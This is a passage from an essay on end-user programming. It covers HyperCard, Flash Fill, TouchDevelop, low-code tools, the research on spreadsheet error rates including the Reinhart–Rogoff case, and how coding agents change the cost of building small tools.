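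VisiCalc also failed as a product. In 1985 Lotus bought the company that had developed it and stopped selling the program. Users moved to Lotus 1-2-3 and later to Microsoft Excel, which kept the same grid of numbered rows and lettered columns. Enough people wanted a spreadsheet that the idea's survival didn't depend on any one company's decisions.

Changes in technology also hurt HyperCard. Apple had designed it for black-and-white screens, and its colour add-ons were awkward. The web then let anyone with a text editor publish pages to readers who didn't own a Mac. Marriott remembered that people at Claris thought of stacks as things to distribute on floppy disks, and that hardly anyone there saw how HyperCard and the web might benefit each other. This is one employee's recollection, but the dates fit. It helps to explain why HyperCard faded after about 1994, though not why so few of its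 users were building things before then.

HyperCard was also hard to explain. When Espinosa had to describe it to Apple's marketing staff, he compared it to a joke product that was both a floor wax and a dessert topping. According to TidBITS, most Mac users could say what a spreadsheet was for, but HyperCard had no such obvious purpose. Espinosa still predicted in 1994 that it would be an important tool in the nineties because it "didn't take sides" between programming and multimedia. By 2000 it was all but dead, in the words of The Eclectic Light Company's *How the Mac didn’t bring programming to the people*.

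The blogger John Gruber was harsher in *Why HyperCard Failed* (2002), writing that stacks never felt like real Mac software, partly because they hid the menu bar, and that ordinary users seldom used or liked them. He gave no figures, and HyperCard's three million active users suggest that quite a few people did use stacks. But he also noticed that the people who wanted HyperCard back were those who had developed stacks, as one would expect if most users never had.

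### Programs from examples

Another approach is to try to avoid code altogether. In programming by demonstration, a person carries out a task and the system infers a program that repeats it. In programming by example, the person supplies inputs with the outputs they want. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) discusses both as ways to reduce people's reliance on coding.

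The best-known commercial product is Flash Fill, a feature of Excel. Suppose a column contains names such as "Chen, Li", and the user types "Li Chen" beside the first one. Flash Fill looks for a short text-handling program that turns the first into the second, then offers to apply it to the rest of the column. In general, given inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and desired outputs $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the system needs a program $p$ such that

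$$p(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Usually many programs satisfy this condition, so the system must also choose among them. "Take everything after the comma" and "take the first word after the comma" both turn "Chen, Li" into "Li Chen", but they give different answers for "Garcia, Maria Elena". A second example would resolve the ambiguity, but the user has to notice it first, which is harder in a list of twenty thousand names than in a list of twenty.

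Flash Fill was meant to spare people from code, and Sarkar notes that Microsoft first released it without showing users the programs it generated. Microsoft later extended the feature to show a formula in some cases, so that people could check and debug it.

Flash Fill probably benefited from handling a narrow range of tasks. A few examples are often enough to show how to rearrange a name, but they couldn't convey the rules of a payroll system. It also appears inside a program that people already have open, next to the data they want to change. Earlier systems for programming by demonstration lacked at least one of these advantages, and most remained research projects.

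### Visual programming and TouchDevelop

In a visual language, the user connects boxes or blocks on the screen instead of typing statements. Prograph, which appeared on the Mac in 1989, showed a program as a diagram in which data flowed from top to bottom through a series of operations. It won awards but never reached a wide audience. Scratch, a language for teaching children, uses blocks whose shapes fit together only where the combination makes sense, which prevents many syntax errors.

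Nardi and Miller doubted that pictures were the key, since spreadsheet formulas are text and users coped well with them. A prototype built by researchers at Ink & Switch partly supports this view. Users linked cards on a canvas, so that one card might hold a table of pupils' grades and the next filter it. The researchers liked that the system blocked connections that made no sense. But the links cluttered the screen, and the layout that made the program clear often differed from the one people wanted for their material.

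Microsoft Research created TouchDevelop to make programming possible on a phone. Users tapped to choose each kind of statement and typed only names and expressions. The language also gave them built-in access to the phone's camera, sensors and music. *A Comprehensive Field Study of End-User Programming on Mobile Devices*, by Li, Xie and Tillmann, analysed all 17,322 scripts that 4,275 users published between July 2011 and February 2013. Tillmann was one of TouchDevelop's creators.

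Nearly three-quarters of the scripts had fewer than 100 lines, although the largest, a game, had 5,030. On average, scripts called a ready-made operation at least once every two lines, so users were mostly combining existing features, much as spreadsheet users do.

The researchers also followed 816 people who had published their first script more than a year earlier. After one or two scripts, 68.3% stopped publishing. Another 22.1% were very active at first and less so later, and 9.6% became more active after a slow start. Over the same period, the number of scripts published on the service grew from 939 in the first three months to 6,673 in the last three. New users arrived quickly enough to hide the fact that most people soon stopped publishing.

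This is the best measurement of persistence for any tool discussed here, but it covers only published work. Some people may have kept writing scripts for themselves, and others may have got what they wanted from their first one. The study also classes 74.2% of users as "novices", but this is not a direct measure of skill. It is based on how many scripts they published, how many language features they used and how many positive reviews they received, so an experienced programmer who tried TouchDevelop once would probably count as a novice.

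Li and colleagues didn't ask people why they stopped. They may have stopped because programming was difficult, or because they had been curious about programming a phone but had no particular job for it to do. The teacher with the museum trip, by contrast, has to set a price whether or not she enjoys using a spreadsheet.

### Low-code and its forecasts

Low-code and no-code products are mainly for businesses. To build an application for requesting leave, an employee might define a table with columns for the person, the dates and the status, then drag matching boxes onto a form. On a settings page, the employee might choose a rule such as "when the status changes to approved, send an e-mail". The product creates the database and the screens.

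If no more than two people from the same team may be away on the same day, the application has to compare each request with all the others and count the overlaps for every date. It also needs a policy for when two managers approve requests at the same moment. Unless the product has a setting for this, the employee must write a query or a formula, or connect a series of boxes that amounts to a loop. TidBITS complains that low-code and no-code tools in general remove the code but still require users to learn programming abstractions in each product's own language or interface. It adds that most charge expensive monthly subscriptions that many individuals can't afford.

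Ink & Switch points to a further obstacle in tools such as IFTTT, which connects services and devices with "if this, then that" rules. Someone who wants a smart plug to turn on a lamp every evening has to leave the app that controls the plug and learn a different set of concepts. A spreadsheet user typing numbers into a table can add a formula in the next cell.

Businesses often call employees who build their own applications "citizen developers". In 2011 the research firm Gartner forecast that they would build at least a quarter of new business applications by 2014. In 2021 it forecast that 70% of new applications in organisations would use low-code or no-code technologies by 2025, up from less than 25% in 2020.

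Both forecasts are hard to check. Few companies keep a list of every small application their staff make, and a vendor's count of registered users would include people like the two-thirds in the TouchDevelop study who soon stopped. The later forecast is also about the technology, not who uses it, so it could come true because professional developers had adopted low-code tools, as they had adopted 4GLs. According to TidBITS, something similar happened to FileMaker, whose maker turned in the late 1990s towards professionals who built databases for clients. Without counts of who builds what, the forecasts are not evidence that non-programmers took over much of the work.

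### Help from colleagues

Spreadsheets have limits too, but users often got past them with help. Nardi and Miller found that most spreadsheets in the offices they studied were the work of more than one person, although they had begun by assuming that one person made a spreadsheet alone.

Betty, the finance chief of an eight-person company, laid out her own spreadsheets and wrote the basic formulas. When she needed a graph or a complicated formula, her colleague Buzz, a professional programmer, added it to her spreadsheet. Many offices also had what Nardi and Miller call a "local developer", someone who does the same kind of work as everyone else but has learned more about the software and enjoys it. Local developers wrote the difficult parts for their colleagues, taught them new features, and sometimes asked programmers for help.

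At APEX, the company that Rockart and Flannery studied, most other people stopped programming because local specialists had arrived. Betty was able to carry on because Buzz's contributions fitted into a spreadsheet that she had designed and largely understood.

Gantt and Nardi (1992), in *Gardeners and Gurus*, found local experts among users of computer-aided design software. They interviewed 24 people, including architects and engineers, at seven companies. Some employers had made the role official. A large corporation called its experts "gardeners" in mechanical engineering and "gurus" in electrical engineering, and one guru spent all his time supporting seven engineers. Managers saw the benefit because central support departments had long backlogs and knew less about the work. This arrangement was closer to the one at APEX, however. Of the seven ordinary users in the study, four had done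 no programming or customising at all, and three of those said they preferred it that way.

TouchDevelop users had a different kind of community, an online library where anyone could copy and change any published script. About 58% of scripts were modified versions of earlier ones, but roughly three-quarters of those were people's changes to their own scripts, so only about 15% of all scripts built directly on somebody else's. Li and colleagues suggest that users had trouble finding suitable code and understanding it without a description. A colleague can provide both the code and the explanation. Sarkar describes such "hallway experts" as ideal teachers because they already know what the learner is trying to do.

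Help of this kind probably widened the spreadsheet's lead, since the more people in an office used one, the easier it was to find somebody to ask. Help could also come from outside the office. Louis, a semi-retired engineer in his seventies, had never used any other computer program. He avoided the manual and learned Lotus 1-2-3 from his son, and after about a year he was using it to analyse test data from radar designs. He also used it as his word processor.

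## How often are spreadsheets wrong, and why do their makers miss it?

Researchers, accountants and tax inspectors have checked several hundred working spreadsheets for mistakes. In the more thorough audits, most spreadsheets contained at least one mistake, though usually only one or two formulas in a hundred were wrong.

### Where the 94% comes from

People often quote the figure that 94% of spreadsheets contain errors. Raymond Panko, a professor at the University of Hawaii, compiled it in 2005 from seven audits of 88 spreadsheets. For 43 of them he also had a cell error rate, the share of formula cells that contain a mistake, and it averaged 5.2%. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, set out the audits behind both numbers:

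| Audit | Spreadsheets | With errors | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | not reported |
| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | not reported |
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | 100% | 1.2% |
| Lukasic, 1998 | 2 | 100% | 2.2% |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | 0.4% |
| Clermont, 2002 | 3 | 100% | 3.0% |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | 100% | 6.9% |

That makes 83 faulty spreadsheets out of 88, but the auditors defined "faulty" differently. In *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), Panko notes that the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted only spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%. KPMG counted "major errors", and Butler, who audited spreadsheets for the British tax authorities, counted errors large enough to justify a demand for more tax. Most of the seven auditors explained little about what they counted or how they looked for it.

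The 5.2% average is less reliable than the 94%. Lawrence and Lee's 30 spreadsheets make up 70% of the sample for the 5.2%, and their 6.9% is the share of cells about which auditors raised "issues" when they first saw a model. The makers then revised each model six times on average before it was finished. Powell and colleagues calculate that without those 30 spreadsheets, the average drops to 1.3%, based on only 13 spreadsheets. The 94% falls only to 91% without them, because 53 of the other 58 spreadsheets had errors.

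The average also depends on which audits are included. Panko's table from 2000 included two older ones, and overall the auditors found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets. Most of these came from one 1992 study by Butler, who again reported only errors that affected the tax bill and found them in 11%. Panko argues that the older auditors used methods that would have missed most errors, which seems likely. But the newer samples could be unusual too. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, points out that auditors may get spreadsheets that somebody already suspects, which would make the figure too high, or ones that people value and have already checked carefully, which would make it too low.

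The 94% figure is often quoted without these caveats. In August 2024 the science news site Phys.org ran the headline *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). The study, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (2024) by Poon and colleagues, is a literature review, not a new audit. Panko's 94% does not measure how many spreadsheets had critical errors, because the audits behind it used different thresholds or didn't state one.

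### An audit of fifty spreadsheets

Powell and colleagues wanted a better estimate, so they audited 50 spreadsheets from companies, a bank, a college, a state agency, business school contacts and software firms' websites. They asked contributors for important spreadsheets that had been in use for some time. They left out very simple ones and some that relied on complex macros (small programs inside a spreadsheet).

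The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours' training. They first ran two checking programs, which flagged problems such as references to blank cells and mapped which formulas were copies of others. A lone number in a row of copied formulas suggests that somebody typed over one of them. The auditors then read every formula they hadn't yet reviewed and varied the inputs to see how the results changed.

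The researchers found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets (94%), affecting 4,855 of 270,722 formulas (1.79%). More than a third of the errors were numbers typed directly into formulas, such as 0.2 in place of a reference to the cell that holds the tax rate. Such a formula gives the right answer until the rate changes. When the researchers counted only wrong results, 43 spreadsheets (86%) and 0.87% of formulas had errors. Under the broader definition, which includes typed-in numbers, nearly half the spreadsheets had errors in less than 2% of their formulas, while one had errors in 28%.

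These figures may be too low. The auditors worked without the makers, so they accepted a suspicious formula unless they were confident it was wrong, and they couldn't tell whether a spreadsheet was solving the right problem. They spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) suggests they may have missed the kinds of error that checking programs can't find.

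However, some of what an outsider takes for an error may be deliberate. Powell and colleagues examined another 25 spreadsheets, from five organisations, for *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), and this time asked the makers about everything that looked wrong. The makers confirmed 117 of 381 suspected errors, and 47 of those 117 had no effect on the numbers, according to *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016). Some makers may have been reluctant to admit a mistake, but they also knew things about their spreadsheets that the auditors didn't.

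Bradley and McDaid (2009), in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics*, report that of 25 spreadsheets, nine had no errors, six had errors that changed nothing, and ten had errors with effects ranging from about $217,000 to $110.5 million. Whether an error of that size matters depends on the total and what people use that total for. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), Panko writes that errors big enough to affect a decision or a financial statement are very widespread, but that "show stopper" errors occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets.

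### From one formula to a whole spreadsheet

Most spreadsheets can contain an error even when almost every formula is right, because each spreadsheet has so many formulas. Suppose each formula has a probability $p$ of being wrong, so it is right with probability $1-p$. If mistakes are independent of each other, all $n$ formulas are right with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one error is

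$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each formula independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of being entirely correct, and so about a 63% chance of containing at least one error. To reduce that to 5%, the maker could get only about one formula in every 2,000 wrong.

Pryor, who reviews spreadsheets professionally, applied the same formula to six spreadsheets she had worked on. One had 67,013 formula cells, but only 351 of them were distinct and the rest were copies. With $p = 1\%$, its chance of containing an error is 97%. For another, with 37 distinct formulas, the chance is 31%. She found it hard to test these predictions because people had rarely written down what the spreadsheets were supposed to do.

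Pryor counted distinct formulas because copies break the independence assumption. If somebody copies a wrong formula into 200 more cells, all 201 are wrong. Panko's method counts that as one mistake, while Powell's counts all 201 cells. Powell found about ten affected cells for each mistake, so it would be wrong to use Powell's 0.87% as $p$ when $n$ counts only distinct formulas.

Copying a formula can also create a mistake. If the teacher planning the museum trips forgets the dollar signs in `$B$2`, the formula copied for the second trip takes the ticket price from an empty cell. The spreadsheet treats that cell as zero, so the pupils on the second trip pay only for the coach.

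Errors in distinct formulas aren't fully independent either, since one person usually writes many of the formulas and may misunderstand the same thing each time. People also differ in how careful they are. If half of all spreadsheets came from people who never make mistakes and half from people who get 2% of formulas wrong, the average error rate would still be 1%. But with 100 formulas each, only 43% of the spreadsheets would contain an error, instead of 63%. Since Powell and colleagues found such uneven error rates, the simple formula probably overstates how many spreadsheets are faulty.

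### Experiments with known answers

In a laboratory, researchers can set a problem with a known solution and see every mistake. Brown and Gould (1987) asked nine highly experienced spreadsheet users to build three spreadsheets each from written problems. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% had errors, and all nine people made at least one. In the experiments Panko had collected by 2000, about a thousand people built 1,170 spreadsheets, and 51% were wrong, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

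Panko and Sprague asked people to work out the cost of building two types of wall, a task designed to need almost no specialist knowledge. The instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days on either type, so the labour came to $2 \times 3 \times 8 = 48$ hours. Anyone who forgot the crew size got 24. Panko (2016) reports in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* that more than half of the mistakes were omissions, almost all of this kind, and only 3% were slips such as typing errors.

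About 35% of the undergraduates' wall spreadsheets were wrong, against 24% for business students with at least 250 hours' experience building spreadsheets. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Other research Panko cites suggests beginners make up to about twice as many errors as experienced people.

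It is unclear how well these laboratory results apply to offices, and *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* calls their relevance "questionable". Someone who builds a budget at work knows the business and may use the spreadsheet for months, so they have more chances to notice an error than a laboratory participant does. But they also work on larger spreadsheets, with interruptions, and nobody has a correct version to check against.

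Other experiments tested how well people find errors when they check a finished spreadsheet cell by cell. In nine such experiments, with over 1,000 participants, people found 60% of the errors on average. Some errors were much harder to find than others. In a study by Anderson, experienced developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than one in ten developers found each of the three hardest errors, and nobody found all 14.

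Extra readers help more with some errors than with others. If three people each have a 60% chance of seeing an error and work independently, the chance that at least one of them sees it is $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%. If each has only a 10% chance of seeing it, the combined chance is about 27%.

### Confidence

Brown and Gould's nine participants were on average "quite confident" that their spreadsheets were accurate, or four on a five-point scale. Because such a rating is hard to interpret, Panko asked students in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2003) to estimate the probability that they had made an error in a two-year income forecast they had just built. Those who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. When Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they had made no errors, well over half raised their hands.

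People catch many of their own mistakes, which may be part of the problem. In a 1984 study by Allwood that Panko describes, students solving mathematical problems noticed 83% of their slips in carrying out a calculation, but fewer than half of their errors in choosing a method and none of the steps they had skipped. A spreadsheet maker who keeps finding and fixing typing errors will think they are good at finding errors in general. But nothing on the screen draws attention to a missing step, such as the rule about rooms that was left out of the clinic receptionist's tool.

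Panko also thinks that makers rarely get the feedback that would correct their confidence. Research on experts suggests that experience without such feedback isn't enough. Blackjack dealers see huge numbers of hands but don't need to analyse them, and they judge the odds no better than other people. Expert bridge players review each hand afterwards, and their confidence matches their results much better. People who never test their spreadsheets finish sooner and learn only about the errors that happen to cause trouble.

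Panko tried giving people some of this feedback in advance by telling one group of students what percentage of earlier students had got the same problem wrong, while telling a control group nothing. He describes the result as "modestly successful". Textbooks often recommend putting all the assumptions in one section, but in an unpublished study, Panko found almost the same error rates in spreadsheets with and without such a section. In his view, glancing over the results to see if they look reasonable is popular but doesn't work.

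Working together made a bigger difference. In the slow-cooker experiment, 27% of the spreadsheets built by groups of three had errors, against 86% for people working alone. But there were only 15 groups, and an earlier experiment found a much smaller difference, with error rates of 64% for groups of four and 79% for people working alone. Groups also sometimes ignored a member who had noticed a mistake. Panko and his co-author Halverson called these "Cassandra errors", after the prophet nobody believed.

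### Are professionals any better?

Professional programmers make mistakes at rates similar to those of spreadsheet makers. Panko cites four large collections of inspections of commercial software, in which between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines were wrong. In 14 laboratory studies of people building spreadsheets alone, an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong. The comparison is rough, since a line of code isn't the same as a cell and the spreadsheet makers were mostly students. But it gives little reason to think end-user programmers are unusually careless.

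Professional programmers spend about a third of their development effort on testing, and errors still remain in 0.1% to 0.3% of their lines of code. If spreadsheet makers could reduce errors to 0.2% of formulas, a spreadsheet with 100 distinct formulas would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error, instead of 63%. Yet few spreadsheet makers test systematically, and few organisations require them to. An actuary told Pryor that "in a 1% world, we can't afford to test our spreadsheets properly", where 1% refers to the expense level for a type of pension.

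A little evidence from real offices suggests that care reduces errors. In Powell's study of 25 spreadsheets, all five from one organisation were free of errors, and the auditors called them "works of art". *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) attributes this to a disciplined development process, but that is a guess, because the auditors had studied the spreadsheets and not how people made them. The organisation might have hired very good people. Powell and colleagues wrote in 2009 that there was still no scientific evidence from the field that any recommended practice reduces errors.

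So testing and review probably account for most of the difference, but they need something to test against. Pryor once had to find out whether a spreadsheet handled capital allowances, a form of tax relief, correctly. Nobody would say what the correct treatment was. Somebody had given the developer an undocumented spreadsheet to imitate, and it turned out to come from a competitor.

### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

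The best-known spreadsheet error is in "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. For 20 advanced economies, they sorted each year from 1946 to 2009 into one of four groups by the country's ratio of public debt to GDP. Growth averaged about 3% to 4% in the three lower groups, but −0.1% when debt was above 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted to cut deficits cited the paper widely. The US congressman Paul Ryan called it "conclusive empirical evidence" in his 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed.

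In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin report that they could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results from the data the two had put online. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet. One formula averaged rows 30 to 44, but the countries were in rows 30 to 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The error is easy to miss because an average of 15 countries looks much like an average of 20.

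The published figure for high debt was the average of seven countries' own averages. In order, these are Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States:

$$\frac{2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 - 7.9 + 2.4 - 2.0}{7} \approx -0.1$$

Somebody had copied New Zealand's figure wrongly from another sheet, entering −7.9% instead of −7.6%. Correcting the formula's range then adds only Belgium, with 2.6%, to this group, because Austria and Denmark never had debt that high, and Reinhart and Rogoff had deliberately left out the years in which Australia and Canada did. The average of the eight countries is 0.3%.

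Herndon and colleagues got to 2.2% by also changing two things that Reinhart and Rogoff had done on purpose:

| Change, each added to the ones above | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| As published | −0.1% |
| Correct the copied number | 0.0% |
| Correct the range of the formula | 0.3% |
| Put back the omitted years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand | 1.9% |
| Give every year equal weight, instead of every country | 2.2% |

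The order of the last two changes affects how important each one looks. If the weights change first, the average rises from 0.3% to 1.9%, and restoring the omitted years adds only the last 0.3 points. This is because New Zealand, without its omitted years, had only one year of high debt, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted for as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years of high debt. The formula error changes the average by 0.2 to 0.5 points, whichever of the other changes are made.

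Those decisions are matters of judgement. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, admits the formula error but calls its effect minor. He says weighting countries equally is normal in international finance because it stops one country's peculiarities from dominating, and that the data for the omitted years still had unresolved problems. Reinhart and Rogoff, in *Responding to Our Critics*, quote the econometrician James Hamilton, who thought it "quite unjustified" to suggest a deep flaw in their method. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 consecutive years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year, since each year's growth is related to the last. They object that Reinhart and Rogoff's paper didn't justify its weights or explain why it left out some years but kept the United States, whose economy shrank in three of its four years of high debt.

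Even the choice of source for New Zealand's early growth figures mattered more than the formula error. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) tried two sources after correcting their spreadsheet, and average growth at high debt was 1.0% with one and 2.0% with the other. They point out that they had emphasised the median, which the correction moved only from 1.6% to 1.9%. In Herndon and colleagues' version, high debt still went with slower growth (2.2%, against 3.2% in the next group down), but growth no longer collapsed above 90%. Neither calculation shows whether debt slows growth or slow growth pushes up debt.

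An auditor who knew no economics could have found the wrong range, but checking the formulas would not have settled how much weight to give New Zealand. In their first reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, the two economists called it "sobering" that they had made the error "despite our best efforts to be consistently careful". While preparing the correction, they checked every cell and found a few blank entries that could also make the formulas give wrong results.

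## Which obstacles does generative AI remove, and which does it leave?

Spreadsheets let people avoid most of the work of programming. But anyone who wanted a program with its own forms and screens usually had to learn a general-purpose language, and beginners got stuck on much more than its syntax.

### Six barriers for beginners

Ko, Myers and Aung (2004), in *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems*, studied beginners learning Visual Basic.NET, a Microsoft programming language. According to Ko's *Barriers to Successful End-User Programming*, over thirty students built simple applications and could ask teaching assistants about any problem they felt unable to overcome. The assistants recorded each problem and what the student had already tried. The problems fell into six groups. The clinic receptionist would have met all six kinds if she had written her double-booking tool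 herself.

Design barriers are computational problems that the students had no training in, such as sorting and searching. The receptionist would have to work out how to compare every appointment with every other one without reporting each clash twice. A coding agent does this routinely. However, this narrow sense of "design" doesn't include deciding that a shared room counts as a clash.

Selection barriers arise when a programmer can't find the ready-made component for a job such as keeping time. Use barriers arise when the programmer has found the timer but can't work out how to start and stop it. The clinic tool needs a component that reads spreadsheet files, and somebody has to specify which row holds the column headings. An agent has been trained on many examples of the common components, can look up the documentation for others, and can try again if the first attempt fails.

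Coordination barriers concern the rules for how parts of a program communicate. Several students couldn't send data from one form to another. The clinic tool similarly has to pass the uploaded list to the page that shows the clashes, but an agent writes both pages, so it can make them work together.

The remaining two barriers, understanding and information, appear when the program misbehaves. Understanding means forming a hypothesis about the cause, and information means gathering evidence to test it. If the tool shows an empty page, the receptionist would have to guess why and then find a way to look inside the running program. An agent can read the error messages, inspect the data and open the page in a browser. Ko had earlier built a debugging tool for these two barriers called the Whyline. It let people ask why something had or hadn't happened in a 3D animation, and it drew its answers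 from a record of the program's run. In a user study, it cut debugging time by a factor of eight. People can now ask an agent the same question in their own words, but the answer may be wrong if the agent hasn't run the program to check.

According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the design barrier comes from the difficulty of solving problems, and the other five come from programming interfaces that are hard to use. An agent handles those interfaces for the user, so most of the obstacles in the 2004 study have largely gone. But the study recorded only problems that students noticed and asked about. A student whose program ran but gave a wrong answer might not have noticed, and so might have asked nothing. Similarly, the receptionist might not notice when her tool misses a clash.

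### What agents can build now

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, run by the company Vals AI, of how well models can build a web application from a short description. Its 100 specifications include a habit tracker, a service for finding parking and a system for approving purchases. Models have up to five hours to build each application. Another AI system then tests it in a browser as a user would. On a social network, for example, it might create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out.

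In March 2026 the best of 16 models passed 61.8% of the tests in Vals AI's Vibe Code Bench. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) lists a selection of nine recent models that scored between 86% and 92% by October. At that time a model passed a test if at least 90% of its steps worked. In November Vals AI began to require every step to work and re-graded the same applications, which lowered the scores. Under the stricter rule, Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 83.5% (Vals AI, *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, 2026).

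These scores are averages across applications, so a model can score 83.5% even if fewer than 83.5% of its applications work completely. A parking service that can do everything except take bookings might still pass many of its tests. Vals AI reports that no model consistently builds applications that pass every test. But the price is very low for what people get. Claude Fable 5.2 took about 41 minutes and $22 per application, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75% for 58 cents.

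The benchmark leaves out the job of deciding what to build. Product managers and software engineers reviewed the specifications for gaps and ambiguities. Vals AI wanted independent developers who followed the specifications to be able to pass every test, and it made them longer than a typical vibe-coding prompt. The receptionist had no such reviewers, and her request left out the rule about rooms. But she can look at the result and ask for changes, while the models in the benchmark must submit their work without user feedback. So the scores could overstate or understate how well a model would do for her.

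The models also work in a prepared environment that supplies a database, a login system, a payment service in test mode and a substitute for e-mail, with the necessary keys and addresses already in place. The finished application runs only inside the test system, so nobody has to put it on the internet or keep it running. Even with this help, the best model in March passed only 30% of the tests for seven applications that needed both payments and e-mail, against 71% for those that needed neither. The newest models probably do much better, since overall scores have risen so much. The scores don't measure security, code quality or ease of maintenance.

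### From a preview to a working tool

On 23 November 2026 a reporter for Zhejiang Online, a Chinese news site, tried to build an app as part of an article on vibe coding. The reporter asked Tencent's WorkBuddy for an assistant that would study the site's articles and write new ones from interview recordings and other material. WorkBuddy's plan was to learn the site's style from 300 to 500 articles. Ten minutes later, without writing any code, the reporter had an interface for pasting in recordings, text and pictures, choosing a type of article and saving drafts.

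When the reporter tried the app with real material, it needed much more setup before it could write an article. It had to connect to a large language model, so the reporter had to apply for an API key, a secret code that the model's supplier uses to identify which account to charge. It also needed a back end, the part of an application that runs on a server. Keys usually belong there, because visitors can read any code that a web page sends to their browser. The reporter would also have had to pay each time the app used the model. To use the app on a phone, the reporter would have had to upload the files, arrange hosting and create a web link. WorkBuddy's site offers tutorials on building apps, but the reporter thought a complete beginner would still find them difficult.

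This was one attempt with one product, and an app that writes articles is a demanding choice because it needs a language model every time someone uses it. Malo and colleagues point out that software written with AI doesn't have to use AI when it runs. The clinic tool only compares times, so running it wouldn't require paying for a model.

The tool still needs the appointment list, though. The receptionist may be able to export the list and upload it by hand every morning. If she wants the tool to read the booking system directly, an agent might write the code in minutes, but the system's supplier has to offer a connection, and somebody at the clinic has to approve it because the list contains patients' names.

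Products can remove some of the other steps. App builders already supply the database and login system, and a service could include hosting and access to a model in its subscription, so the user never needs an API key of their own. The user would still have to pay for as long as they used the tool, and would depend on the company staying in business.

Malo and colleagues set out what an organisation would pay over $T$ months if it built a tool instead of buying one. In a slightly simplified notation, the total is

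$$B + V + M + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t + m_t) + \lambda F$$

Here $B$ is the cost of building the tool, $V$ the cost of checking it and $M$ the cost of moving over from the old system. Each month adds $h_t$ for hosting and any AI the tool uses, and $m_t$ for maintenance. The last term, $\lambda F$, is the expected cost of failures. Malo and colleagues don't estimate these amounts, and they leave open whether better agents will reduce the costs of checking, maintenance and failure as well as building.

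Suppose building a tool used to cost $5,000 and everything else costs $2,000 over its first year. If an agent reduces the building cost to $50, the total falls from $7,000 to $2,050. Even a perfect coding agent could then save only the remaining $50 on building. Brooks reached the same limit in his arithmetic about accidental work.

### When a program is worth the effort

Most people who make a small tool for themselves put in mainly their own time and concentration. Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* treats this as an investment. A person spends attention on writing a program in the hope of saving attention later, but the program may save nothing or even create more work. People often weigh the effort against the possible saving without being aware of it. Blackwell gives the example of someone who stays up late to press "record" on a video recorder, either because the timer might not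 work or because learning to set it is too much trouble.

In a simple version of the model, let $S$ be the minutes a program saves if it works, $E$ the minutes it takes to make and $q$ the chance that it fails. Making it is worthwhile if

$$(1-q)S > E$$

Suppose the receptionist spends ten minutes a week looking for double bookings by eye, or 500 minutes in a working year of 50 weeks. These figures are invented, but they show how much an agent could change her decision:

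| | Learning to program | Using a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved in a year if the tool works | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of failure | 50% | 20% |
| Expected minutes saved | 250 | 400 |
| Minutes spent making it | 2,400 | 90 |
| Expected gain in minutes | −2,150 | +310 |

Given these hours and risks, a weekly chore had to take at least 96 minutes for learning to program to save as much time as it took within a year. With the agent, a chore of a little over two minutes is enough. This comparison somewhat understates the value of learning, because the 40 hours would also help her with her next program. But few people have enough chores that long to make up the difference, which helps explain why most never started learning.

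Using an agent also changes the kind of risk. A beginner who fails to write a program usually ends up with no program and loses the time spent trying. An agent nearly always produces something that runs, so failure is more likely to mean a tool that seems to work but doesn't. If the receptionist still spends five minutes a week on checking, the tool saves at most 250 minutes a year and her expected gain drops from 310 minutes to 110. If she repeats the whole check by hand, she saves nothing. If she doesn't check, a missed clash mostly wastes the patient's time, which her expected gain doesn't include.

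Blackwell tested the model by simulating one small task, correcting a repeated spelling mistake either by hand or with search-and-replace, so the test did not measure how people decide to build applications. The model could still explain why capable people avoid programming. They judge the effort and risk from past experience, and never examine an option that looks like too much work at first glance. Someone who gave up on programming years ago may therefore not discover that it now takes less effort.

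### The generative shift

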